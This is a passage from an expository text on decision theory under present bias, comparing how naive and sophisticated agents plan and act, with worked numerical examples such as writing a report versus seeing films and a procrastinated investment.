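If self 3 writes when she is indifferent, waiting at date 2 has a cost of 4 for self 2, so self 2 waits. Self 1 then expects the report to be written at date 3, at a cost of 4 to her, and prefers to write it herself at a cost of 3. If self 3 waits when she is indifferent, the cost of waiting for self 2 rises to 8, so self 2 writes. Self 1 then leaves the report to self 2, at a cost of 2.5 to self 1. The two coherent strategies are therefore (Y, N, Y, Y) and (N, Y, N, Y). The agent writes the report at date 1 under the first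 and at date 2 under the second, entirely because of what she would choose at date 3, even though she never has to make that choice under either strategy.

Coherence requires a single letter at date 3 but doesn't determine which one, so theorists usually add a rule. Sarver describes the sophisticated agent's strategy as a subgame perfect equilibrium between her selves, in which each self does the best she can at every history given what later selves will do. When there are several such equilibria, he selects the one in which an indifferent self completes the task. In this example his rule picks (Y, N, Y, Y), although self 1 would prefer the other equilibrium.

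Ties are less troublesome for a naive self. She still has to settle on one action for each history, but she thinks her later selves will be indifferent between actions exactly when she is, so the tied actions have the same value to her.

An indifferent self might also toss a coin. Let q be the probability that self 3 writes the report. Waiting then costs self 2

4q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 4q,

which is more than 5 if q is below 3/4. So self 2 writes if she thinks self 3 is less than 75% likely to write, and waits if she thinks it more likely than that. The entry for date 3 is now a probability instead of a letter. There is still only one entry, because everyone who plans around date 3 has to use the same q.

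### When the agent cannot tell histories apart

So far, each self has known which history she is at. If she forgets, she may be unable to tell several histories apart, and then she must act the same way at all of them. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

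The driver faces two motorway exits that look alike, and at either one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. He would like to pass the first exit and take the second, but he cannot follow that strategy because it requires different actions at histories he cannot distinguish. His strategy therefore specifies a single action for both histories. This is fewer than one action per history, so imperfect recall does not make the longer description necessary.

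The absent-minded driver, who cannot tell his two exits apart, complicates the idea that a self controls only her present action. He gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. If he does not randomise, his best plan is to drive on. But that plan takes him past both exits, so when he comes to one, he might think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now then seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and he wants to change his plan, even though his tastes have not changed and he always knew that he would come to an exit. However, this calculation treats his action at the other exit as fixed. If he reasons this way at one exit, he would reason the same way at both, so he would leave at the first and get 0.

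The driver does better by randomising. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff before setting out is 4p(1 − p) + p², which has a maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. An agent who remembers everything never gains from randomising by her own ranking, because she values a random choice between two actions no more than the better of the two.

### Should a strategy depend on the agent's state of mind?

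The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks the usual notion of a strategy is too narrow for a different reason. It makes each action depend on external events, as a complete chess strategy does by specifying a move for every position on the board. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn argues that future action should depend on the agent's future decision situation, meaning her beliefs, her desires and anything else that determines what it is rational for her to do.

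The usual account handles decision situations that change because of new information well. But people also forget things, acquire new concepts, get bored with old pleasures and learn to like new ones, and they plan for these changes. For example, they write things down before they forget them, and a person who has given up smoking refuses a cigarette because he is afraid of becoming addicted again, even though he might well enjoy it.

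In Spohn's formal version of the usual account, a strategy s consists of a present action a and a further strategy s(δ) for every decision situation δ that the agent might be in next. Its value is

EU(s) = Σ_δ P(δ | a) · EU_δ(s(δ)),

where EU_δ is expected utility as she would calculate it in situation δ. If only her information changes, each EU_δ uses the same utility function with updated probabilities, so it makes sense to average them. If her desires change too, the terms come from different utility functions, and an average of them no longer has a clear meaning.

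One reply is to include beliefs and desires in the history, since a change in taste is also an event. Suppose there is an even chance that before date 3 the agent stops liking the star of the great film, so that she would lose only 2 by missing it. The film at date 4 still matters to her as much as before. Date 3 then splits into two histories. If she has stopped liking the star, she loses 2 by writing the report and 6.5 by waiting, so she writes. If she has not, she waits as before. The strategy has an action for each case, and since each history determines her state of mind, any rule that depends on her state of mind also depends on her history.

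This answers the part of Spohn's objection about what a strategy can depend on, except where forgetting prevents the agent from knowing her history or where she cannot describe the change in advance. For example, if she will acquire a concept she does not yet have, she cannot put a branch for it in her tree.

The tree and the predicted actions don't determine how self 2 should value those actions. In the example, she has to decide whether to write the report now, at a loss of 5, or wait. If she waits, there is an even chance that self 3 will write it and miss a film she no longer cares about. Self 2 might value missing the film by her own present liking for it, which gives a loss of 8/2 = 4, or by the liking she will have by then, which gives 2/2 = 1. The expected loss from waiting is (4 + 6.5)/2 = 5.25 in the first case, so she should write now, and (1 + 6.5)/2 = 3.75 in the second, so she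 should wait.

Spohn's own solution is for the agent to judge beforehand whether each possible future self would have a point of view superior, inferior or incomparable to her current one. Learning usually gives her a superior point of view and brainwashing an inferior one, while a change of taste may make the old and new ones incomparable. Roughly, she should seek superior points of view, guard against inferior ones and not mind about the rest. This adds substantially to the theory, since U_h evaluates every path by her current preferences, however well informed or educated her later selves may be. But the addition is to the standard for judging strategies, so a strategy still needs to specify only one action per future history.

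### Hammond's use of "coherent"

Meder and colleagues cite a 1976 article by the economist Peter Hammond, *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*. Hammond uses "coherent" in a different sense. He asks whether the choices a person with changing tastes makes from different sets of options fit a single, unchanging preference ordering.

A sophisticated agent can have a coherent strategy in every problem she faces and still fail Hammond's kind of test. In the original cost version, she writes the report at date 2. Suppose her employer moves the deadline forward to date 3. Self 3 would then have to write the report, so self 2 would leave it to her, because self 2 discounts the cost at date 3 to 8/2 = 4, which is less than the 5 for writing at date 2. Self 1 foresees this and writes at date 1, at a cost of 3 rather than 4. Removing date 4, which she was not going to use, makes her switch from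 date 2 to date 1, even though date 2 is still available. No fixed ranking of the dates could produce both choices. Yet her strategy has one action per history in both cases, (N, Y, N, Y) under the old deadline and (Y, N, Y) under the new one.

A naive agent fails too. With the deadline at date 3, she waits twice and writes the report at date 3. If date 2 were also unavailable, she would choose between 3 at date 1 and 4 at date 3, and she would write at date 1. Again, removing a date she did not use changes her choice.

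The two senses coincide in practice for some preferences. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei give conditions for what they call effective consistency, where naive and sophisticated agents consume the same amounts and a single unchanging utility function accounts for what they do. They also point out that in general there is no reason to expect the two types to agree.

Logarithmic utility is an exception. Suppose someone has 60 to spend over three periods, gets utility ln c from consuming c in a period, and has β = 1/2 and δ = 1. A naive self 1 spends 30 and intends to spend 15 in each later period. Self 2 gives period 3 only half the weight of her own, so she spends 20 and leaves 10. A sophisticated self 1 foresees that self 2 will spend two thirds of whatever she receives. With logarithmic utility, this changes the value of any amount saved by the same constant,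 so she also spends 30.

Both types therefore consume 30, 20 and 10, as would a person with unchanging tastes who gave the three periods weights of 3, 2 and 1. The two types still hold different strategies at the start, because the naive self 1 expects to divide the remaining 30 equally, while the sophisticated self 1 expects to consume 20 and then 10.

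## How a naive agent forms an optimal strategy

The naive spender in the last example planned to spend 30, 15 and 15 but spent 30, 20 and 10, because each self made a new plan and carried out only its first entry.

### Planning, acting and planning again

A naive agent, as He and Zhou describe her, looks for the best solution from the vantage point of the present moment only. At each history h she goes through the same steps:

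1. She considers every strategy for the rest of the tree and values each by her present preferences, assuming that all her later selves will follow it.
2. She adopts the best one, s_h.
3. She takes its first action, s_h(h).
4. At the next history she sets the rest of s_h aside and starts again.

Her behaviour is therefore

σ(h) = s_h(h).

This σ is a complete strategy, since we can work out what she would plan even at histories she never reaches. But she never considers σ as a whole or compares it with anything else, and only an observer puts it together.

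A naive agent needs no unusual reasoning to form an optimal strategy. Under O'Donoghue and Rabin's rule for a one-off task, a naive person acts today if today is the best of the remaining dates by her current preferences. Someone without present bias follows the same rule with different preferences.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting makes the calculation easier still. From tomorrow on, today's weights are exponential, so a naive self expects to behave from tomorrow like someone without present bias. In a Markov decision problem, let V(s′) be the value of reaching state s′ for a person who has no present bias and decides optimally from there. In state s, the naive self picks the action a that maximises

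u(s, a) + βδ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

V does not depend on β, so it only has to be calculated once, for all the selves.

Under risk, replanning can reverse a plan. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* describes a gambler who acts on distorted probabilities. Before he starts, he plans to keep playing while he is winning and to leave if he loses. Once he is playing, he may instead leave when he is ahead and stay when he is behind.

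### The report on four Saturdays

The table gives the cost that each self in the film example assigns to writing the report on each remaining date.

| Self | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Optimal plan | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | (N, Y, Y, Y) | N |
| 2 | | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | (N, Y, Y) | N |
| 3 | | | 8 | 6.5 | (N, Y) | N |
| 4 | | | | 13 | (Y) | Y |

Self 1 sees the mediocre film and plans to skip the good one to write the report. Self 2 sees the good film and plans to skip the great one. Self 3 sees the great film, knowing she will miss the best. The agent writes the report on the last Saturday and misses a film worth 13 to her, when she could have written it on the first and missed one worth 3.

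For dates 2 to 4, self 1 plans (Y, Y, Y) and self 2 plans (N, Y, Y), so they disagree about date 2. For dates 3 and 4, self 2 plans (Y, Y) and self 3 plans (N, Y), so they disagree about date 3. Each new plan differs from the previous one only in the action for the current date.

Each plan is optimal for the self who makes it, provided that her later selves follow it. But the resulting behaviour, finishing at date 4, is the worst possible outcome for both self 1 and self 2. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, quotes Blackorby and co-authors as saying that such behaviour, in retrospect, "makes no sense from any point of view". That is a little too strong here, because self 3 gets exactly what she planned. No self planned the whole sequence, but the last self with a real choice will always approve of the part that remains.

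In the reward version, selves 1 and 2 both plan to save the coupon for the last film, and only self 3 departs from this plan, by using the coupon. Someone without present bias would write the report at date 1 and use the coupon at date 4. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in general, a naive person never does a task with immediate costs earlier than someone without present bias, and never does one with immediate rewards later.

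### When a best plan exists

If there are finitely many histories and actions, there are finitely many strategies, so at least one must be best. In the film example, Self 1 has only eight strategies to compare.

With no final date, there may be no best plan. Suppose a prize is worth 1 − 1/n if the agent takes it at date n, and again β is 1/2 and δ is 1. Self 1 gets nothing by taking it today. Taking it at a later date n is worth ½(1 − 1/n) to her, and waiting one more date is always worth slightly more, so no date is best. If δ is below 1, discounting eventually outweighs the growth of the prize, and some date is best.

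In a Markov problem with finitely many states, V exists and the naive self has a best action in every state if payoffs are bounded, δ is below 1, and each state offers finitely many actions. The actions can instead form a continuous range, such as an amount to spend, if the range includes its endpoints and payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the agent's choice.

Under these conditions, the 2014 claim by Meder and colleagues that both types can form optimal strategies at every history is easy to accept for naive agents, since each plan solves an ordinary optimisation problem. (Meder and colleagues left the claim out of the abstract when they published the article in 2017.)

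A naive agent with present bias may need a new optimal strategy at each history, because its selves do not share a utility function. *Optimality, Equilibrium, and Curb Sets in Decision Problems Without Commitment* (Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, 2019) examines infinite problems in which there is one self for each history and all the selves do share the decision maker's utility function. It shows that the strategies that are optimal from every history onwards in these problems are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria between the selves.

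Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) point out that Strotz's model is discontinuous even when the agent is fully sophisticated, and is therefore ill-defined when there are more than two periods of choice. A sophisticated agent forecasts what her later selves will do. A tiny change in payoffs can switch a later self from one action to another, which makes the earlier selves' prospects jump. A naive agent avoids this difficulty because she makes no such forecast.

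### A task that never gets done

Without a deadline, a naive agent can make an optimal plan every day and never do the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, consider a task that costs c on the day the person does it and brings a benefit v on every day after that. For today's self, doing it now is worth

−c + βδv/(1 − δ),

and doing it d days from now is worth

βδᵈ(−c + δv/(1 − δ)).

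Never doing it is worth 0. If the task is worth doing at all, the best future day is tomorrow, because any further delay only shrinks the value. Comparing today with tomorrow, she waits if

c(1 − βδ) > βδv.

The left-hand side is her gain from moving the cost to tomorrow, and the right-hand side is the one day of benefit she loses.

Suppose that c is 100, v is 5, β is 0.9 and δ is 0.99. Doing the task today is worth 345.5 to her, tomorrow about 351.9, and the day after about 348.4, so her optimal plan is to do it tomorrow. The next day she faces the same figures and again plans to wait a day, so she never does the task. She gives up 345.5 to gain an extra 6.4 and ends up with 0. Unlike in the film example, every self gets her worst possible outcome.

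The benefits after the first day do not appear in the condition for waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that a person chooses which task to plan by its long-run value, but that whether she ever does it depends on the immediate cost and what she would lose by a short delay. A better option can therefore make her worse off. Suppose her only option is to put her savings into a simple fund, at a cost of 10 and with a benefit of 3 a day. She would do it at once, because waiting would gain her 10 × 0.109 = 1.09 and lose her 0.891 × 3, or about 2.67. Now suppose she could also research the best investment, with the cost of 100 and the benefit of 5 from before. Investing in the simple fund today is worth 257.3 to her, and doing the research tomorrow is worth 351.9. She therefore plans to do the research tomorrow, but she keeps putting it off and never invests.

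### Strotz's planner in continuous time

Tyson worked out how Strotz's original agent, who can change his plan at any instant, uses up his stock if he is naive. The agent starts with a capital stock K, which earns a return while he consumes from it, and he must have nothing left at date T. At every date t, he looks for the consumption plan that maximises his discounted utility from t to T, given his current stock h(t).

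Tyson solves the problem in two steps. He first finds the plan that the planner makes at t, which is a path kᵗ taking the stock from h(t) down to zero at T. The planner follows this path only for an instant, so the plan settles only how fast the stock is changing at that moment:

h′(t) = (kᵗ)′(t).

This equation is the continuous version of σ(h) = s_h(h). On a graph, the actual path touches each plan at the moment the planner makes it, has the same slope there, and then diverges from it. Tyson solves the continuous equation for h to get the actual path of the stock.

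He obtains explicit formulas for two common families of utility functions, with a return that is linear in the stock and almost any form of discounting. The simplest case has logarithmic utility, no interest and no other income. Write D(t) for the total weight that the planner at t gives to all the time from t to T. He then consumes at the rate

h(t)/D(t).

The naive spender with 60 follows the same rule in discrete time. Self 1's weights of 1, ½ and ½ add up to 2, so she spends 60/2 = 30.

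One of Tyson's results contradicts a common belief that hyperbolic discounting leads people to save too little. A standard hyperbolic formula gives a payoff at distance d the weight

(1 + qd)^(−r/q),

which approaches exponential discounting at rate r as q approaches 0. Tyson used it in a problem with no interest and no other income, for one of his families of utility functions. He found that raising q makes the planner consume later. In a continuous version of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, raising the extra discount on the near future makes him consume earlier. The difference lies in how the formulas use their parameters. Raising q while holding r fixed increases the weight on every future date, whereas a larger short-term discount lowers it. More discounting of any kind tends to bring consumption forward, and a discount rate that falls with distance does not by itself cause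 undersaving.

Tyson also gives an example of saving for retirement. A person starts at age 20 with no assets, his income peaks at 50 a year when he is 40, and savings earn 4%. At every age he discounts roughly the next three years at 8% a year and the time after that at 3%. If he can borrow freely, he borrows at first and begins to save at about 28, and his savings peak at about 190. If he cannot borrow, he spends all his income until he is about 30, but his savings later reach about 232 and he consumes more in old age.

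### Learning from broken plans

By the third Saturday, the agent in the film example has broken her plan twice. The investor who always means to start tomorrow may have broken hers hundreds of times. It seems they ought to notice, but O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that their analysis depends on people not fully recognising the problem. The person must either fail to learn the full extent of her self-control problem, or know about it in general but keep underestimating it in each particular case.

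*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* gives a procedure by which a naive agent could learn the sophisticated strategy. She faces the same problem repeatedly, and in each round she expects her later selves to do what they did in the round before. In the cost version, she begins with (N, N, N, Y). In the next round, self 1 expects that if she waits, the report will not be written until date 4, at a cost of 6.5, so she writes it at once for 3. Self 2 would also write it, and self 3 would still wait, so the new strategy is (Y, Y, N, Y). One round later, self 1 expects self 2 to write the report, so she waits. The strategy becomes (N, Y, N, Y), which is the sophisticated one. If the deadline is T periods after the first date, the procedure takes at most T − 1 rounds, which is two here because T is 3.

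But this agent learns more than a real person could observe. After the first correction she writes the report at date 1, so she never sees what self 2 would have done. A person who learned only from what she saw might write the report at date 1 every time, still believing that she would otherwise put it off until date 4.

*Learning Self-Control* (Ali 2011) models a decision maker who is partly aware of her temptations, learns about them from experience and chooses how far to commit herself. Ali shows that even a rational learner may never become fully sophisticated, and he gives necessary and sufficient conditions for her to do so. One obstacle is that a person who removes a temptation cannot find out how she would have responded to it. But when Ali applies his result to present-biased saving, he finds a justification for assuming that people are sophisticated. The objection therefore has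 some force for decisions that people face repeatedly, such as how much to spend.

Rational learning also requires some initial doubt. A person who is certain that she has no present bias will remain certain under Bayes' rule, however many plans she breaks, and must explain her behaviour in some other way. The person in the model by Heidhues and colleagues remembers his actions but not the momentary impressions that led to them, and he explains the actions by reconstructing those impressions on the assumption that his motives were better than they were.

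For example, suppose a student goes to m − βh parties a month, where m is how much fun he expects them to be, h = 4 is the later harm to his studies, and β = 1/2. He forms m by averaging this month's impression of parties with his general opinion of them. His impressions average 10. If his general opinion is also 10, he goes to 10 − 2 = 8 parties. But he thinks he gives the harm its full weight, in which case he would have gone to 8 parties only if m had been 12. He concludes that parties are more fun than he thought, so he goes to more of them. His general opinion settles at 14, so m averages (10 + 14)/2 = 12 and he goes to 12 − 2 = 10 parties. Because he mistakenly believes he gives the harm its full weight, he also expects to go to 14 − 4 = 10, so he sees no reason to change his opinion again.

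The student has noticed his broken plans and now predicts his behaviour correctly, but he goes to 10 parties when he would have gone to 8 if he had understood himself. His predictions also go wrong when the harm changes. If it doubles to 8, he expects to cut down to 14 − 8 = 6 parties, but he goes to 12 − 4 = 8.

A mistaken explanation of his own behavior can also help a naive agent. Heidhues and colleagues consider someone who repeatedly divides work between now and later. His present bias makes him put work off, and he concludes that he must often be very busy. On an ordinary day he then thinks he is less busy than usual, so he is willing to do a reasonable amount. In some cases he ends up working exactly as someone without present bias would, but under other assumptions he does too much work early on.

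On this account, the investor would probably eventually stop believing that she will invest tomorrow. But she could make the same mistake with her next task, just as someone whose earlier diets have all failed may expect to stick to a new one.

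## How a sophisticated agent forms an optimal strategy

A sophisticated agent who cannot bind herself follows Strotz's consistent planning, which means choosing the best of the plans that her later selves will carry out. She finds those plans by working backwards.

### Working backwards from the last choice

A sophisticated agent starts with the last histories at which she will have a choice. No later self can interfere there, so the self at each of these histories takes the action she likes best. The agent treats those actions as settled and moves back one step. Each self there can predict what will follow and chooses the action she likes best given that. The agent repeats this until she reaches the present.

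The resulting strategy σ satisfies

U_h(σ(h), σ) ≥ U_h(a, σ)

for every history h and every action a available there. Each self's action is best for her, given the actions that σ assigns to later histories. This is the subgame perfect equilibrium mentioned earlier. The strategy is optimal in a limited sense, since the condition compares σ only with strategies in which a single self acts differently.

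In a Markov decision problem, the agent needs two calculations for each state. Let W(s′) be the value, leaving out β, of reaching state s′ and following σ from there. The self in state s picks the action a that maximises

u(s, a) + βδ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) W(s′).

The naive agent's formula is the same except that it has V, the value for someone without present bias, in place of W. The sophisticated agent then works out what the chosen action is worth to earlier selves:

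W(s) = u(s, σ(s)) + δ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, σ(s)) W(s′).

β is missing from the second formula because an earlier self sees both today's payoff and the later ones as future payoffs, so she doesn't favour today's.

For the report on four Saturdays, the calculation runs from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Date | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, for the self who decides | Action | Eventual cost, before halving |
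|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | None (she must write) | Y | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 13/2 = 6.5 | N | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 13/2 = 6.5 | Y | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5/2 = 2.5 | N | 5 |

The strategy is (N, Y, N, Y), and the agent writes the report at date 2 at a cost of 5. Self 2 writes it only because she expects that self 3 would wait if the report were still unwritten at date 3.

### When foresight helps and when it hurts

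In the reward version, self 3 would use the film coupon on the great film, so a sophisticated self 2 uses it a week earlier, for a reward of 5, as the earlier comparison showed. Self 1 foresees this and compares 3 now with 5/2 = 2.5, so she uses the coupon at once. The strategy is (Y, Y, Y, Y), and the agent sees the mediocre film.

A naive agent does better. Selves 1 and 2 wait because they expect to save the coupon for the last film, but self 3 gives in and sees the great film, for a payoff of 8.

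| Agent | Cost version | Reward version |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Date 1, cost 3 | Date 4, reward 13 |
| Sophisticated | Date 2, cost 5 | Date 1, reward 3 |
| Naive | Date 4, cost 13 | Date 3, reward 8 |

Because of the sophistication effect, the sophisticated agent acts sooner than the naive one in both versions. This corrects present bias's tendency to make people do unpleasant things too late, but worsens its tendency to make them take pleasant things too early. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the reward case to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation unravels from the last round. The agent expects to give in near the end, so she gives in a little before that, and so on back to the start.

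The selves disagree, so we need a standard to say that one outcome is better than another. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer the long-run perspective, which gives every date the same weight, as a self would before the first date. However, most of their comparisons don't depend on this choice. In the reward version, even self 1 values the naive outcome at 8/2 = 4 and the sophisticated outcome at 3, so by her present preferences she would be better off if she were mistaken about her future behavior. The comparison between the sophisticated and unbiased agents in the cost version does depend on the standard. From the long-run perspective, writing at date 2 is worse than writing at date 1, because the cost is 5 instead of 3, but self 1 prefers date 2.

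Even a slight present bias can lead to a large loss. Suppose β is 0.9 and there are 50 dates. The cost of a task is 1 at date 1 and rises by 10% at each date, to about 107 at date 50. Because the agent multiplies future costs by 0.9, waiting one date seems to cost only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much as acting now. A naive agent therefore always plans to do the task at the next date, and she ends up doing it at date 50 at a cost of about 107. A sophisticated agent would also wait one date but not two, because 0.9 × 1.1² is about 1.09, which is more than 1. Working back from date 50, she finds that she would act at every even date and wait at every odd one, so she does the task at date 2 at a cost of 1.1.

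If these figures are rewards instead, the naive agent waits until date 49 and gets about 97. The sophisticated agent takes the reward at date 1 and gets 1, because at every date the next self would take the reward, so waiting is worth only 0.99 times today's reward.

Sarver states the general result for tasks whose costs and benefits are at most X. With immediate costs, a sophisticated agent's maximum loss relative to an unbiased agent approaches zero as β approaches 1, but a naive agent's loss can be arbitrarily close to 2X, however small her bias. With immediate rewards, the results for the two types are swapped.

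The sophisticated agent's protection against costly delay comes from predicting correctly when she would do the task if she waited. Suppose the best date has a benefit v and a cost c, and she lets it pass because she will do the task later, with a benefit v′ and a cost c′. She must prefer this, so

β(v′ − c′) > βv − c.

Dividing by β gives v′ − c′ > v − c/β, so she loses less than c/β − c from the long-run perspective. This bound is a ninth of c if β is 0.9.

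Foresight can also make someone do an unpleasant task too early. Sarver gives an example with three dates and β = 1/2, in which the benefits are 12, 18 and 18 and the immediate costs are 3, 8 and 13. The benefit minus the cost is 9, 10 and 5, so an unbiased person acts at date 2. For self 2, acting is worth 9 − 8 = 1 and waiting is worth 5/2 = 2.5, so she would wait. Self 1 foresees this. For her, acting is worth 6 − 3 = 3 and leaving the task until date 3 is worth 2.5, so she acts at date 1, whereas a naive agent acts at date 3.

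The pattern of acting at every other date is strange because adding a date in the distant future changes what the sophisticated agent does now. With 51 dates instead of 50, she would act at odd dates and so do the task at date 1. Sarver thinks this may be unrealistic. He attributes it partly to subgame perfect equilibrium, which also gives implausible predictions in other games, and partly to the artificial certainty of the example. He notes that Carroll and co-authors (2009) added uncertainty and removed the deadline, and found that the agent then follows the same threshold rule at every date.

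### What it means to expect something of oneself

Backward induction relies on the agent's beliefs about her future choices, but nobody can observe those beliefs directly. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, also objects that a game between selves doesn't explain what it means for a single person to plan consistently. He replaces the game with one person's initial ranking of whole decision trees.

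His main example uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are amber and the rest are blue or green, in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent must choose between a safe option and a bet. Both pay 1 if the ball is green. If it isn't, the safe option pays 1/2. If she chose the bet, she learns that the ball isn't green and must then guess amber or blue, and she gets 1 if she is right. She is averse to unknown odds, so she values every option by its expected payoff under the least favourable mix of balls.

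At the outset, betting and then guessing blue is worth 2/3, because it wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix. Betting and then guessing amber is worth 1/3, because it might win on only 30 balls. The safe option is worth 1/2, so the agent would like to bet and guess blue. But once she hears that the ball isn't green, guessing blue is worth 0 to her, because there might be no blue balls at all. Guessing amber is worth 1/3, because at least a third of the amber and blue balls are amber, so she will guess amber. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the safe option, while a naive agent takes the bet and ends up guessing amber.

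Suppose she ranks three versions of the bet at the outset: one that allows only blue, one that allows only amber and one that allows both. If she is sophisticated, she ranks the blue-only version highest and is indifferent between the other two. She would like to guess blue, but adding that option to the amber-only version doesn't make the bet more valuable to her, so she must expect not to use it. A naive agent would be indifferent between the blue-only version and the one that allows both. Siniscalchi calls an agent sophisticated if removing options that a later self would strictly reject doesn't change how she ranks the tree now.

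These rankings show what the agent expects, but, as Siniscalchi acknowledges, an observer still has to assume that her expectation is correct. If the ball is green, the agent never has to guess, so nobody finds out what she would have done.

The example also shows why a sophisticated agent might refuse free information. If she had to name her colour before learning whether the ball was green, she could choose blue, and the bet would be worth 2/3. Hearing the news first would take away her ability to commit to blue, which is her only reason to refuse it.

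### Ties

Siniscalchi's definition of sophistication deliberately leaves out cases where the later self is indifferent. A stronger version would let the agent remove either of two tied options without changing her ranking. Then whenever a later self was indifferent between two actions, earlier selves would have to be indifferent too. This is false for a present-biased person. In the earlier example where writing the report at date 4 costs 16, self 3 is indifferent between writing at date 3 and writing at date 4, but self 2 counts the two costs as 4 and 8. Siniscalchi proves that, under mild conditions, the stronger version would rule out dynamic inconsistency in his setting.

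He breaks ties according to the preference of the preceding self. On his account, consistent planning is backward induction with this rule added. In the cost version, self 2 wants self 3 to write the report, so self 3 writes it. Sarver's rule, that an indifferent self completes the task, gives the same result.

The two rules can give different results when rewards are immediate. Suppose the last film in the coupon problem is worth 16. Self 3 is then indifferent between 8 now and 16/2 = 8 later. Under Sarver's rule, she uses the coupon, which starts the unravelling, so the agent sees the mediocre film, worth 3, at date 1. Under Siniscalchi's rule, self 2's preference breaks the tie. She values the last film at 8 and the great one at 4, so self 3 waits. Waiting is then worth 8 to selves 1 and 2, so they wait too, and the agent sees the last film.

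The rule matters only if the last film is worth exactly 16. Self 3 uses the coupon if the film is worth 15.9 and saves it if the film is worth 16.1, whatever the rule. But the outcome at the start still jumps from 3 to 16 as the value of the last film passes that point.

### When there is no equilibrium

In a finite tree, backward induction always produces at least one strategy. It can fail to produce one if an earlier self can choose from a continuous range, because a small change in the earlier choice may cause an abrupt change in a later self's choice.

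Suppose that in the cost version self 2 can buy a treat that self 3 will receive only if she writes the report. A treat worth x to self 3 costs self 2 x today. Self 3 now compares 8 − x for writing with 6.5 for waiting, so she writes if x is above 1.5 and is indifferent at exactly 1.5. If she writes, the total cost to self 2 is

x + (8 − x)/2 = 4 + x/2.

At x = 1.5 this comes to 4.75, which is less than the 5 for writing the report herself. If self 3 writes when she is indifferent, self 2 buys a treat worth exactly 1.5. If self 3 waits when she is indifferent, self 2 needs a treat worth slightly more than 1.5. Whatever treat self 2 picks, a cheaper one would also work (1.501 instead of 1.51, for example), so she has no best choice. Therefore no equilibrium has self 3 waiting when she is indifferent.

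Letting self 2 settle the tie solves the problem here. With more selves it may not, because a tie-break that suits one self can leave the self before her without a best choice. In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari gave an example in which consistent planning has no solution.

The results depend heavily on the functional form. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, study people who spend down their wealth over a finite life, with a standard family of utility functions. They find exactly one equilibrium for any positive discount factors. They warn that with no final date, an equilibrium in which every self follows the same rule may not exist if the agent is biased towards the future, with β above 1.

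### Several equilibria when there is no last date

Without a last date, the agent has nowhere to start working backwards. The equilibrium condition still makes sense, but many strategies may satisfy it.

Recall the investor who never got round to her research. Doing it today is worth 345.5 to her, doing it tomorrow about 351.9, in two days about 348.4, and in three days about 344.9. If she is sophisticated, she will therefore wait one or two days but not three. One equilibrium is for her to be willing to do the research on every third day and to wait on the days between. On a waiting day, the next day on which she would do it is at most two days away, so she prefers to wait, but on every third day the next such day is three days away, so she prefers to do the research immediately.

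There are three equilibria of this kind, which differ in whether the first working day is today, tomorrow or the day after. She finishes within three days in all of them, whereas the naive investor never starts. But her preferences don't determine which one she is in. Nicolas Vieille and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2009 that Markov decision problems can have several solutions under this type of discounting.

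Sarver describes how this could go wrong if the investor believes each day that she is in the equilibrium in which she works tomorrow. Her strategy each day is coherent and would be an equilibrium if she kept to it, but she waits forever. Foresight rules this out by requiring her to predict the same action for a given date from one day to the next.

Equilibria can also differ in how far the selves trust each other. Suppose a person can exercise each day at a cost of 3, which brings her a benefit of 5 the next day. Let β be 1/2 and δ be 0.8. Today's exercise alone is worth

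−3 + 0.4 × 5 = −1

to today's self. Exercise on a later day is worth −3 + 0.8 × 5 = 1 as of that day, before today's self discounts it. If she exercises today and every day after, the total is worth

−1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = −1 + 0.4 × 5 = 1.

(These figures leave out any benefit from yesterday's exercise, which she gets anyway.) Every self would rather they all exercised than none did.

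Never exercising is still an equilibrium. Each self expects the later selves not to exercise, whatever she does, so exercising would only lower her payoff by 1. In another equilibrium, she exercises every day as long as she has never missed one, and stops for good after the first miss. Before any miss, a self gets 1 from exercising and 0 from skipping, so she exercises.

But it is hard to see why she would give up for good. The day after a miss, she faces the same problem as on the first day, and she could start again and get 1 instead of 0. If earlier selves expect her to do that, the threat of giving up does not deter them from resting. Resting today and exercising from tomorrow on is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, so every self would rest and leave the exercise to the next.

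In 1996, Narayana Kocherlakota proposed reconsideration-proofness as a test for such cases. It applies to problems that look the same at every date. An equilibrium passes if continuing with it is worth the same after every history and no other equilibrium with this property is worth more. Giving up for good after a miss fails the test because the value of continuing then falls from 1 to 0.

The test doesn't condemn her to inactivity. Suppose that she always exercises if she exercised the day before, and exercises with probability 1/6 if she did not. Let W₀ be the value, leaving out β, of the future from the day after a miss. It satisfies

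W₀ = (1/6) × 5 + (5/6) × 0.8 × W₀,

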